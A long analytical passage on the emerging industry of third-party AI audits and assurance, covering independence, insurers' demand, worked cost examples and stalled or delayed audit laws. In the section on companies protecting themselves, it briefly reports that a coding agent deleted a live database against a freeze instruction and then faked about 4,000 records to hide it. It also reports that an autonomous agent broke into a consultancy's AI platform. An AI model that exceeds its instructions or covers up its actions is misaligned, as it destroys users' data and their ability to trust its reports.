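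This arrangement could save the government some work, because it would supervise five or ten regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies. The regulators would also have a reason to report rivals that cut corners. A regulator could hold licences in several countries, so an AI company could satisfy several governments by dealing with one regulator, even if those countries had not first agreed on a common standard.

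Hadfield and Clark expect licensing to attract money. Non-profits that test models today would receive larger donations, or would become companies and raise investment. Apollo Research became a company and raised investment in January 2026, although it had no licence to apply for. In Hadfield and Clark's theory, the legal duty to hire a regulator creates the market and investors follow, but much of the industry has taken investment first. Their theory therefore supports preparing for a mandate, but doesn't suggest that early firms could manage without one.

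No government has yet adopted the full model. Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors, California will designate auditors but requires no audits, and the FRONTIER Act, which would do both, is still a bill.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition needs enough clients to support several regulators, which is difficult if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. Frontier AI is close to that situation. The two also acknowledge that a private regulator might help its clients cheat, and that the government would still need money and technical staff to catch it. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX as failures of this kind, and accept that regulatory markets "only work if governments are willing to regulate private regulators". Clark's employer would be one of the companies choosing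 a regulator, so it could gain from a lenient version of the scheme.

Anthropic has changed its mind about how soon testing should become compulsory. The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quotes both of the company's positions in an analysis of SB 813. In March 2024, Anthropic expected that the law would eventually require some form of third-party testing before developers could deploy models widely. But it thought nobody yet knew which standards would be appropriate or effective, and that the way to learn was "to prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it".

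In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests by a qualified third party for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three dangers. Amodei compared the system to aircraft regulation and wanted it to include the power to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Under a framework that Anthropic published with the essay, developers would have to start working with an independent evaluator within six months after the law was enacted. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish its own review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

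Both positions assume that a legal requirement will come, so the main change is in timing. Amodei's reason was that once-abstract risks were now "clearly here". That justifies wanting tests sooner, but it does not show that two years of prototyping have produced tests reliable enough to block a release. The framework also asks the government to publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and help new ones get started, so much of the industry would still be developing when the requirement to use it took effect.

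### Let private buyers pay

Few people, if any, seem to argue in detail that private demand alone is enough. Some founders have bet their companies on something close to that view, including Rune Kvist of AIUC, who did not expect regulation to come fast enough. Brundage and colleagues set out much of the reasoning for it, but they don't think markets are sufficient on their own.

They argue first that a customer such as a bank cannot easily check a developer's safety claims before using its frontier model, and that it would be wasteful for every bank to try. One credible audit could serve them all. It could also help a bank that was sued over harm the model caused, because the bank could show that it had relied on a recognised independent assessment. Brown told Fathom that clients struggle to tell which assurance firms can do the work, so the audit would need to come from a firm that the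 bank had reason to trust.

Developers could also gain from audits. Without them, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. An audit would let the careful developer prove its claims and win customers, particularly in government and regulated industries.

Insurers have a different motive for wanting audits, which would give them data to price AI risks. Some have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and hard to price. With data from audits, they could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. Investors may want audits too, since one company's accident can set back a whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident set back nuclear power.

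Groves and colleagues heard similar arguments when they interviewed 15 assurance professionals and other experts. One interviewee's firm, a multinational consultancy, had asked a company it already worked with to get certified, and the request was enough without a law. The process was demanding, but it allowed the company to work with many of the consultancy's peers as well.

Another interviewee compared AI assurance to the seat belt. An engineer at Volvo designed the three-point belt in 1959. The company ran crash tests to prove it worked and gave up its patent rights, and other manufacturers adopted it. Britain required manufacturers to fit belts in 1965 but did not make drivers wear them until 1983. The example shows that a company can lead on safety and profit from it. It gives less support to the idea that private demand is enough, because it took a law to get drivers to wear the belts.

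Private demand for audits protects the public only if the buyers worry about the same harms as everyone else. The retailer with the hiring model can expect lawsuits and lost applicants if the model makes mistakes, so it has a reason to buy a bias audit. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model could help a stranger build a weapon, because other people would suffer the harm and the retailer probably could not have prevented it.

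Brundage and colleagues accept this limit and add that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, have little interest in business customers or even in releasing products, so customers can put little pressure on them. The paper therefore recommends that governments demand audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and treats a general mandate as a hedge in case the market proves too weak. Groves and colleagues also warn that demand may be too weak or scattered to support the industry, and two of their interviewees saw too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation and liability.

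### Put independence first

METR could probably grow faster if it charged developers for its evaluations. It refuses their money because an assessor has little to offer outsiders who do not believe it. AVERI takes a similar position.

Brundage and colleagues explain that a ban on payment by results is not enough, because an auditor paid the same whatever it finds may still soften a report to win the next contract or keep its access to the developer's models. They want auditors to hold no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, to keep audits separate from consulting, and to avoid relying on any one client for a large share of their revenue. Rules in other fields often limit a single client's share to 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that an auditor specialising in them might be unable to stay below that limit, so Brundage and colleagues suggest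 that AI may need a higher one.

The paper instead proposes changing who pays. Insurers, regulators or a common fund could hire the auditors, but the paper does not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. It calls for progress by the end of 2026, before the industry grows much further. The urgency makes sense because a few small organisations can change how they charge more easily than a large industry with hundreds of contracts and investors who expect a return.

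People who study audits often use stricter definitions than the law does. Groves and colleagues call an assessment "second-party" if the assessor has a contract with the company, and "third-party" if the assessor has no such contract, as when a journalist investigates or a government appoints the auditor. By this definition, most firms that sell assurance do second-party work. The auditors that developers hire under the Illinois Act will also be second-party, although the Act calls them independent third parties.

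Poor early audits could also damage the reputation of later, better ones. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn that audits and standards led by industry "lack credibility and undermine other efforts". If they are right, a slow start is worth accepting, because the first scandal in a field that grew quickly on developers' fees might lead people to distrust all its reports, including the honest ones.

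A strict independence rule that excluded everyone with shares in AI companies could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations specialising in frontier safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people full-time, and many experts own such shares. The paper therefore proposes that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, while other team members need only disclose theirs. Chowdhury told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" because so little of the necessary infrastructure exists.

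Some people in the industry think supervision can solve the problem without changing who pays. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a cybersecurity and compliance firm, told Fathom that paid assessors will always look less than impartial. He proposes accreditation, so that every assessor has to follow the same rules.

METR and AVERI are giving up income from developers on the assumptions that these payments would affect what assessors find or publish, and that donors, governments or insurers will cover the cost instead. If the payments would have no such effect, refusing them does little more than make the assessors look more independent. If other funders don't cover the cost, the public may get a few excellent evaluations while most models go unchecked.

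### Doubt the enterprise

Trade associations and critical scholars both doubt that private AI audits can do what their supporters hope. The associations want governments to hold off on audits until proper standards exist, while the scholars want governments to regulate AI companies more directly.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued for waiting in a letter opposing AB 1405, the bill that created California's register of AI auditors. The Assembly committee quotes them as calling the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They say it lacks standard procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct, and the resources to audit complex systems. They want auditors to have recognised credentials, keep clients' secrets and face consequences for misconduct. They also want standards that courts and investors can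 use to judge whether an audit report is reliable.

Fathom and its interviewees mostly agree with the associations on the facts. Brown called the field "the Wild West" because no firm standard defines sufficient testing. But Fathom treats this as a reason to start building the industry now, while the associations treat it as a reason not to rely on auditors yet. The associations also speak for companies that would have to pay for the audits and open their records, so delay would suit many of their members, though that doesn't make their description of the field wrong.

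It is harder for the associations to explain how good standards could develop without practice. In its objections to SB 813, the California Chamber of Commerce praised the established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. But AI models change within months, so a standard that took years to write might describe tests for models nobody uses any more. The people writing it would also have had few real audits to learn from.

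AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) objects to audits for almost the opposite reason, that companies find them too easy to accommodate. AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, argues that a company can go through an audit, treat the expense as a cost of doing business and carry on much as before, whereas a rule that bans a practice would make the company stop. AI Now also noted that Microsoft, Google, Meta and other large companies were developing their own auditing tools and methods, which could let them influence what auditors look for.

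Vague audit laws leave room for auditors to use their own methods. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to have their systemic risks audited, but according to AI Now, it left the standard of harm very broad. Deloitte, one of the largest accounting firms, proposed using its own methods to fill the gap. AI Now prefers inspections in which a public authority investigates a suspected breach of a specific rule, as Australia's competition regulator did with the algorithms of the travel website Trivago. Unlike a private auditor, the authority can then punish the company.

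Audits may also shift oversight onto people with far less money than the companies they examine. Sarah Myers West of AI Now said in May 2023 that relying on such auditors to police technology giants was "a fairly weak foundation from which to build".

Other critics focus on "audit-washing", in which a weak audit makes a company look responsible without changing what it does. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, gives an example from privacy. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Google to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme. One assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against Google in several cases during the same period. The assessor had checked Google against the company's own goals. Auditors in Illinois could face a similar problem when they check a developer against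 the safety framework it wrote.

Even a tough and independent audit can achieve little. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018. The 89-page final report, published in July 2020, was scathing, particularly about the company's decision to leave up certain posts by Donald Trump. Facebook promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them, and nothing obliged it to adopt any. This is a problem for the view that independence matters most, because these auditors were clearly independent. Illinois has gone somewhat further by giving its attorney general access to the audit reports.

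Goodman and Tréhu think good audits could change the technology industry as much as financial audits changed business in the 20th century, provided the rules specify who conducts the audit, what it covers, what it is for and which standards it uses. Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, also argue for careful design, and conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involves or relates to algorithmic audits. They warn that, without clear standards, outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim to have passed an audit. *Fairness Audits as Theater* goes further, calling today's fairness audits "legitimation theater" and arguing that structural problems stop them from preventing harm.

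AI Now's argument is strongest if legislators would pass tougher rules when audits were not an option. California's recent record gives some reason to doubt that they would. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, earlier versions of two bills that became law in 2025, one on frontier models and one on companion chatbots, required outside audits. Legislators dropped the audits and kept duties such as publishing safety frameworks and protocols, which left companies with a lighter burden. AI Now could fairly reply that these duties are also mostly procedural, and that years of debate about procedures left less time for anything stronger.

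### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how far a private firm should exercise public authority. But much of it turns on five questions of fact:

1. **Will customers and insurers pay without a law?** If they will, assurance firms can survive a long wait for a mandate. If they will pay only for protection against their own losses, the tests for catastrophic risks will need other funding.
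2. **How large and how certain would a legally required market be?** Preparing for a law makes commercial sense only if the law covers enough companies and arrives before the money runs out.
3. **Does payment by the assessed company change the findings?** METR and AVERI have turned down income because they fear it might, while Apollo believes that it can manage the risk.
4. **Do assurance providers shape the rules in their own favour?** Fathom's sponsorship of SB 813 could be a public service, a way to create customers for the industry, or both.
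5. **What became of earlier assurance markets that formed before binding rules?** Supporters point to the trust that people place in product safety marks, and critics to the credit rating agencies.

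## Whether customers and insurers will pay without a law

Companies already buy AI assurance that no law requires. An insurer may ask for it before offering cover, a customer may make it a condition of a contract, and a company that uses AI may want to find its faults before an attacker does. If these buyers spend enough on the right tests, a mandate is unnecessary. So far they spend most readily on tests for failures that would cost them money. Frontier developers are almost the only commercial customers for tests of catastrophic risks.

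### How an insurer would use an audit

To price a policy, an insurer has to estimate how often a client's AI system will cause a claim and how much each claim will cost. Insurers normally use past claims, but AI changes so quickly that old claims are a poor guide to current systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using test results as well. Performance tests on the system's ordinary work help the insurer estimate how often it fails. Red-teaming helps show how bad a failure could be, for example by finding the most sensitive data an attacker could extract. The insurer would then adjust the price for the client's industry, its safeguards and how heavily it uses the system. The lead author works for AIUC, which would profit from this approach, though the co-authors include staff of established insurers and brokers.

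Suppose a company sells an AI customer-service agent. Its insurer expects 0.16 claims a year, or about one every six years, at $500,000 each, so the expected loss is $80,000 a year. To keep 20 percent of the premium as its margin, the insurer charges $80,000 ÷ 0.8, or $100,000. An audit costs $30,000. If a lower premium is the only benefit, the audit pays for itself only if it cuts the premium by at least 30 percent. For that, the insurer would have to lower its estimate of the expected loss from $80,000 to $56,000.

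These figures are invented, but discounts in other kinds of insurance suggest that 30 percent would be high. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports. The company would lose $5,000 on the audit at 25 percent and gain $10,000 at 40 percent. The cyber figure is probably the better guide, and it is a maximum. A smaller company with a $20,000 premium could not recover the cost of a $30,000 audit even if the insurer waived the whole premium.

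An audit is worth much more to the company if the insurer refuses to cover it without one. Suppose a hospital will buy the agent only from an insured supplier, and the contract would bring in $200,000 a year before insurance and audit costs. The company could pay for both and still make $70,000. Insurers can therefore create much more demand for audits by refusing cover than by offering discounts, but only if they all refuse, because a rival that skipped the audit could offer the same company quicker and cheaper cover.

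### AIUC-1 and the insurers' exclusions

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is a direct attempt to make insurance depend on an audit. AI agents that businesses sell or use must reach set scores in standardised tests, which testers repeat every quarter. The standard also prescribes safeguards against hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, such as filters that check answers against source material. Insurance Journal (2025) reported at AIUC's launch that the price and availability of its cover would depend on the audit results.

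In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, took out the first insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other tests, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, which refers to the insurers only as "leading insurers". The podcast page for The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence* also lists the AI companies Cognition, Ada and Intercom among AIUC's supporters, although supporters have not necessarily bought policies.

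Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have a better incentive than ordinary assurance providers to judge AI systems accurately, because insurers lose money when they are wrong. This argument applies less strongly to AIUC than to a conventional insurer. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the AI security company Mindgard, describes AIUC as earning commission on a partner insurer's policies instead of carrying all the risk itself. Some of that commission is contingent, which in insurance usually means it shrinks when claims are high. AIUC would therefore lose income if it certified bad agents, but its partner would pay most of the claims.

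Other insurers offer dedicated AI cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 14 products and policy extensions that explicitly cover some AI losses. Munich Re has insured guarantees of AI performance since 2018, and the specialist Armilla launched a liability policy in April 2025, whose limit rose to $25 million in January 2026. The catalogue relies mostly on insurers' public statements, so the policies may cover less than their marketing suggests.

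Established insurers have been excluding AI from their ordinary policies. Most of these policies never mentioned AI, so they may cover its failures by default. Trout and colleagues put more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this "silent" category as of March 2026. In late 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley filed an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and fiduciaries. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording (and is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001), introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also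 filed exclusions.

*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026, AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies. But filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Jergler that nobody may know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are doing the opposite and writing AI cover explicitly into their main commercial policies.

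The exclusions could help assurance firms. Munich Re's head of AI insurance predicts "repurchase demand", in which companies that lose cover buy it back through a dedicated policy, perhaps with an audit attached. Companies could also go without cover, or fail to notice that they have lost it. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, said that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026) proposes four policy interventions to build a strong American market for AI insurance. If that market needs government help to develop, it is a weaker argument for leaving assurance to the private sector.

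### Why frontier risks are hard to insure

Insurance works best when clients suffer their losses separately. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year, expects ten losses, or $10 million in total. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $20 million, so the insurer can safely set aside that much. If the clients all rely on the same AI model and would suffer losses at once, the expected loss is still $10 million. But the insurer now has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion, which would bankrupt it if it had set aside only $20 million.

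The second case is closer to how companies buy frontier AI. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for more than 80 percent of the business market for access to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the one truly new problem in insuring AI. None of the insurance products they studied covers losses that build up across the whole market when one model fails.

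For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. An insurer that took this advice would still want to know whether its client had set up a customer-service agent properly, but would have little reason to pay for tests of the frontier model underneath. METR and Apollo Research mostly test frontier models.

Dedicated AI policies also cover at most about $50 million. An incident counts as catastrophic under the Illinois Act once it causes $1 billion in damage, twenty times that amount. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could bear a disaster costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. For anything much larger, they look to government backing, catastrophe bonds and perhaps a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers. Such an insurer might have good reason to inspect its members.

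*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is more hopeful about insuring frontier developers. It accepts that insurers would price the risk crudely, but argues that even a crude premium would make developers pay now for some of the harm they might cause later. They might then do less of the risky activity, even if the premium gave them little reason to do it more carefully. That would be useful, but it wouldn't bring auditors much work. If the premium depended mainly on a developer's size, for example, a good audit wouldn't reduce it.

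### Customers who ask for proof

Large companies often send a supplier a questionnaire before they buy its software, and some now ask how it manages AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends AIUC-1 certification to organisations whose customers or procurement teams want proof of AI governance. A supplier that answers 50 questionnaires a year at ten hours each spends 500 hours on them. If a certificate halved that work and staff time cost $100 an hour, the supplier would save $25,000. A 25 percent discount on the $100,000 insurance premium would save another $25,000. Neither saving alone would cover the $30,000 audit fee, but together they would exceed it.

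In an interview with Fortune (2025), Rune Kvist of AIUC compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a security report that helps start-ups win the trust of corporate customers. The consultancy example from Groves and colleagues suggests that a customer's request can be as effective as a law when the supplier needs the contract.

A buyer can also ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate suits procurement departments because the standard applies to almost any organisation that uses AI and changes only every few years. It is less useful to a buyer that wants to know whether a particular agent works. Trout and colleagues point out that the standard calls for reliability testing but sets no minimum score. The standard also does not mention hallucinations, and it requires the organisation to define and document its own checks.

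AIUC-1 is stricter on this point, but it covers less, takes more effort and changes every quarter. AIUC staff helped write the comparison, and they disclose the conflict of interest. If a tender requires only "an AI certificate", many suppliers will choose the cheapest one, so buyers can create a large market for certificates without creating much demand for thorough tests.

Some buyers want an audit as protection against lawsuits. American courts commonly judge negligence by weighing the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm it would prevent. Trout and colleagues say that a certificate will almost never decide such a case, but that the audit's records can help a company show which precautions it took. They expect US courts to give more attention to NIST's free AI risk framework than to ISO/IEC 42001.

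This demand is only partly private, because it depends on liability law. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that large companies would push for assurance even where no rule required it, because they feared fines from financial regulators or losing access to markets under the EU AI Act. If legislators weakened those laws, some of the voluntary demand would probably disappear.

Governments are buyers too, and Brundage and colleagues want them to demand audits for sensitive uses. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments consider recognising private standards when they buy. Groves and colleagues want policymakers to promote tools such as DSIT's AI Management Essentials to companies buying AI, but that tool is a self-assessment, so it creates no work for outside auditors by itself.

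### Companies protecting themselves

Security testing needs the least help from insurers, customers or governments. Trout and colleagues describe how an autonomous agent broke into Lilli, an internal AI platform with more than 40,000 users at the consultancy McKinsey, and within two hours could read and change its database. In another case, the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up.

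Suppose an incident like one of these would cost a company $2 million and has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. The expected annual loss is $100,000. If a $40,000 red-teaming exercise finds faults whose repair cuts the chance to 2 percent, the expected loss falls to $40,000. The company saves $60,000, or $20,000 after paying for the exercise. If the repairs cost less than that $20,000, it has a financial reason to buy the exercise even if no one requires it.

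Irregular and Gray Swan have built their businesses largely on this kind of demand. Their customers mostly want a list of weaknesses to fix, and they have good reason not to publish it. This red-teaming can make a system safer, and it gives testers experience they could use in later audits. But it doesn't give outsiders a conclusion they can rely on, and the customer decides which weaknesses the tester looks for.

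### What interviews and surveys say about demand

Groves and colleagues' interviews give limited evidence that private incentives are too weak without regulation and liability. Only two of the 15 people they interviewed between November 2024 and February 2025 took that view. The 15 were mainly auditors, model testers, and people who set standards or train and certify practitioners. They overwhelmingly named both regulation and market forces as the main drivers of a more professional industry.

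Most were wary of relying on regulation because governments were moving towards looser AI rules. One, who worked on audit certification, wanted compulsory annual audits to begin in 2027 to give the industry a couple of years to prepare. Two saw a better-developed market in industries that were already well regulated, and one of them gave banking, healthcare and manufacturing as examples. This again suggests that existing laws support some of the apparently voluntary demand.

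Most of the interviewees supply assurance or help others supply it. They know why their clients buy, but know less about companies that never contact them. Many would gain from a mandate, and many from making demand look strong. Groves and colleagues call their evidence partial and acknowledge that the interviewees' incentives may be misaligned. They also cite earlier research by UK regulators, which found that demand for third-party assurance lagged behind supply. All the interviews took place before the exclusions of 2026 and the Illinois Act, so buyers may have become more interested since.

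Surveys of possible buyers look more encouraging. Trout and colleagues cite the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which found that more than 90 percent of business leaders wanted cover for generative AI and that over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it. On a $100,000 premium, that is at least an extra $10,000, which would go to the insurer. But saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to buying, and Kenneally observes that most companies have not bought such policies, which seems inconsistent with the demand reported in the survey.

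A Quinnipiac poll found that 86 percent of Americans supported independent AI safety standards, according to Beinsure's *86% of Americans back independent AI safety standards* (2026). But ordinary people cannot commission an audit of a frontier model, so this support is more likely to affect elections and legislation than assurance firms' sales.

People who think a mandate is unnecessary can point to growing private demand. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that Irregular and Apollo Research have found paying customers and that AIUC has raised $40 million. *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) reports that dedicated AI insurance is gaining ground. The pool of possible customers is also growing, since Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI rose by more than 300 percent in 2025. This is good evidence that some assurance firms can survive without a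 mandate, but weaker evidence that they will do the tests the public most needs.

### Harms to the buyer and harms to the public

The case for private demand depends on who would bear the loss if the AI system failed.

| Failure | Who bears most of the loss | Who has reason to pay for a test |
|---|---|---|
| A customer-service agent promises refunds that the company never offered | The company using the agent | The company and perhaps its insurer |
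| A hiring model unfairly rejects applicants | The applicants, and the employer if they sue | The employer, if it thinks a lawsuit is likely |
| A widely used model fails at thousands of companies at once | Those companies and any insurers that cover them | Mainly the developer, because each customer can do little alone |
| A model helps someone to make a biological weapon | The public | The developer, governments and donors |

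Liability can make a company pay for the harm it causes the public, but only up to what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion causes $100 billion of damage. Even if every victim wins in court, the developer can pay at most $20 billion, and the victims or the government bear the other $80 billion. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore spend too little on preventing such a disaster. Its liability insurer would also undervalue prevention, because it would pay no more than the policy limit.

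Some dangers could also appear before there is a customer to ask for an audit. One person who works on model evaluations told Groves and colleagues that they worried about national security and catastrophic risks while developers are still using a model internally. A bank that can refuse to buy an untested product has no say over a model the developer has not put on sale.

Frontier developers voluntarily pay for some tests for catastrophic risks. They may do so out of concern for safety, to protect their reputations or because they expect the law to require it eventually. If much of this spending is due to an expected mandate, abandoning plans for one could reduce demand that now looks independent of the law. On present evidence, private buyers could probably support a sizeable industry for testing business software and agents, but testing for catastrophic risks needs either a mandate or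 somebody willing to pay for the public's benefit.

### Data that would settle the question

Insurers could supply some of the missing evidence by comparing the premiums they offer to similar companies with and without an audit, and by counting the applicants they refuse until an audit is done. Trout and colleagues want insurance regulators to collect the number of AI policies, the premiums and the share of premiums paid out in claims, as American regulators already do for cyber insurance. Those figures would show how large the AI insurance market is, but regulators would also have to ask which policyholders had bought an audit to find out whether the market supports auditors.

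Assurance firms could break down their revenue by whether each client bought because of a law, a customer's condition, an insurer's condition or its own choice. They would also need to separate revenue from tests for ordinary business losses from revenue from tests for catastrophic risks. If a firm earned 95 percent of its income from protecting corporate chatbots, its financial health would be little evidence of demand for frontier audits.

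Under the Illinois Act, large frontier developers do not have to hire an outside auditor until January 2028, and any that do so earlier may only be preparing for the compulsory audits. Developers that train frontier models but earn $500 million a year or less will remain exempt from the audit duty after that date, which makes them a useful comparison. If many of them buy thorough audits of catastrophic risks anyway because of customers or insurers, the case for a mandate will be considerably weaker.

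## How large and how certain a legally required market would be

A firm that opens before an audit law exists loses money every year in the hope that the law will arrive and bring in enough work to recover the losses. Founders and investors often discuss the size of the future market, but the date of the law matters just as much, and expected dates have recently been unreliable.

### The break-even chance

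The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a specialist firm has $15 million in cash, spends $6 million a year and takes in $2 million a year from customers who buy voluntarily. It loses $4 million a year, so its cash will last 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 years.

Suppose the firm expects an audit law in three years, by which time it will have spent $12 million. If the law arrives, the firm will gain $30 million, counting all its later profit from compulsory audits. If the law never arrives, the firm gets nothing back. It breaks even when the chance of the law, multiplied by the gain, equals the cost:

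chance × $30 million = $12 million, so the chance must be 40 percent.

If the law took effect two years later than planned, the firm would lose another $8 million while it waited, raising the cost to $20 million and the break-even chance to 67 percent. It would also run out of cash 15 months before the law took effect. To survive, it would have to raise at least $5 million from investors who had just seen the law delayed.

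Investors also expect a return for waiting. If they want 20 percent a year, $30 million in three years' time is worth 30 ÷ 1.2³, or $17.4 million, today. The three annual losses of $4 million, each counted at the end of its year, are worth $8.4 million today. This raises the break-even chance from 40 percent to 49 percent. With the two-year delay, the gain is worth $12.1 million and the losses $12.0 million, so the break-even chance rises to 99 percent. A delay can therefore make the investment unattractive even if everyone agrees that the law will pass eventually.

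The gain also depends on market share. The firm might have expected a fifth of the $150 million in profit that all auditors would make. If large accounting firms enter the market and cut its share to a tenth, its gain falls from $30 million to $15 million. Before any discounting, the break-even chance is then 80 percent if the law is on time. With a two-year delay, the firm would lose money even if the law were certain to pass.

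A firm with something else to sell takes less risk. If a security company would buy the firm in the first example for $5 million should no law come, the break-even chance would fall from 40 percent to 28 percent, because 0.28 × 30 + 0.72 × 5 = 12. Irregular and Gray Swan are in roughly this position, since customers want their security products even without a law. A charity such as METR does not need a profit, but its donors still have to decide how many years to fund it.

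### Laws that lost their audits or their dates

Most American audit proposals with a known outcome have failed. California dropped audit requirements from its 2025 laws on frontier models (SB 53) and companion chatbots (SB 243). The SB 53 clause would have required a yearly audit, with the results going to the attorney general, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots that had required outside audits in an earlier version. Four other bills that had included audits were still before the legislature in July 2026. Three still required them, but SB 503, on biased AI in health care, no longer did.

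The audit requirement got further in New York. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the state initially passed it as part of the RAISE Act, but it disappeared during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. A founder who hired staff when the bill passed would have been preparing for a requirement that never took effect.

One of six proposals, or about 17 percent, produced an audit duty, counting Illinois and leaving out the three bills that had kept their audit clauses. That is well below the 40 percent in the example, but a firm does not need every bill to pass. If six bills each had an independent one-in-six chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because the same trade associations use the same arguments in each state. And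 a law on children's chatbots would bring little work to a firm that tests models for help with biological weapons.

A signed law with a fixed start date can still be replaced before it takes effect, as happened in Colorado. The state's AI Act, signed in May 2024, was due to take effect in February 2026, and legislators later moved the date to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the new law drops the original's risk programmes, impact assessments and duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and relies mainly on notices to consumers. Companies might have bought outside help or software for the assessments, but they will need less help with the notices.

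The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Even that date was uncertain when Polis signed the law, because a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The European Union kept but postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions. The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation. The amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)).

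The invented firm would lose about $5.3 million during the first delay, which lasts 16 months, and the full $8 million during the second. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed the duties so that companies would first have the necessary standards and guidelines. That is discouraging for assurance firms that prepared early, because they can hire staff and develop tests but cannot finish the official standards by themselves. If those standards are late again, pressure for another delay will probably return.

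The federal government could also override the Illinois audit duty, although Congress has not passed a law to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main attempts to override state AI laws since December 2025: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge these laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit duty may leave Illinois more exposed to such a challenge than California or New York.

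The FRONTIER Act could do more, but its sponsors have not settled its wording. Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19, Representative Trahan's office published an explanation that called for replacing the bill's ban on new state audit duties with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which probably improves the prospects of floor preemption.

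It is unclear whether the Illinois Act would count as more protective. It requires audits of more developers, but the federal bill would have assessors judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, which the Illinois Act does not require. Even if the federal law replaced the Illinois duty, auditors might keep much of the work. The Illinois Act already lets developers comply through a federal system that state officials have approved, if it includes equivalent outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the auditors would need a federal licence, and a firm that failed to get one would lose its market even though audits were compulsory.

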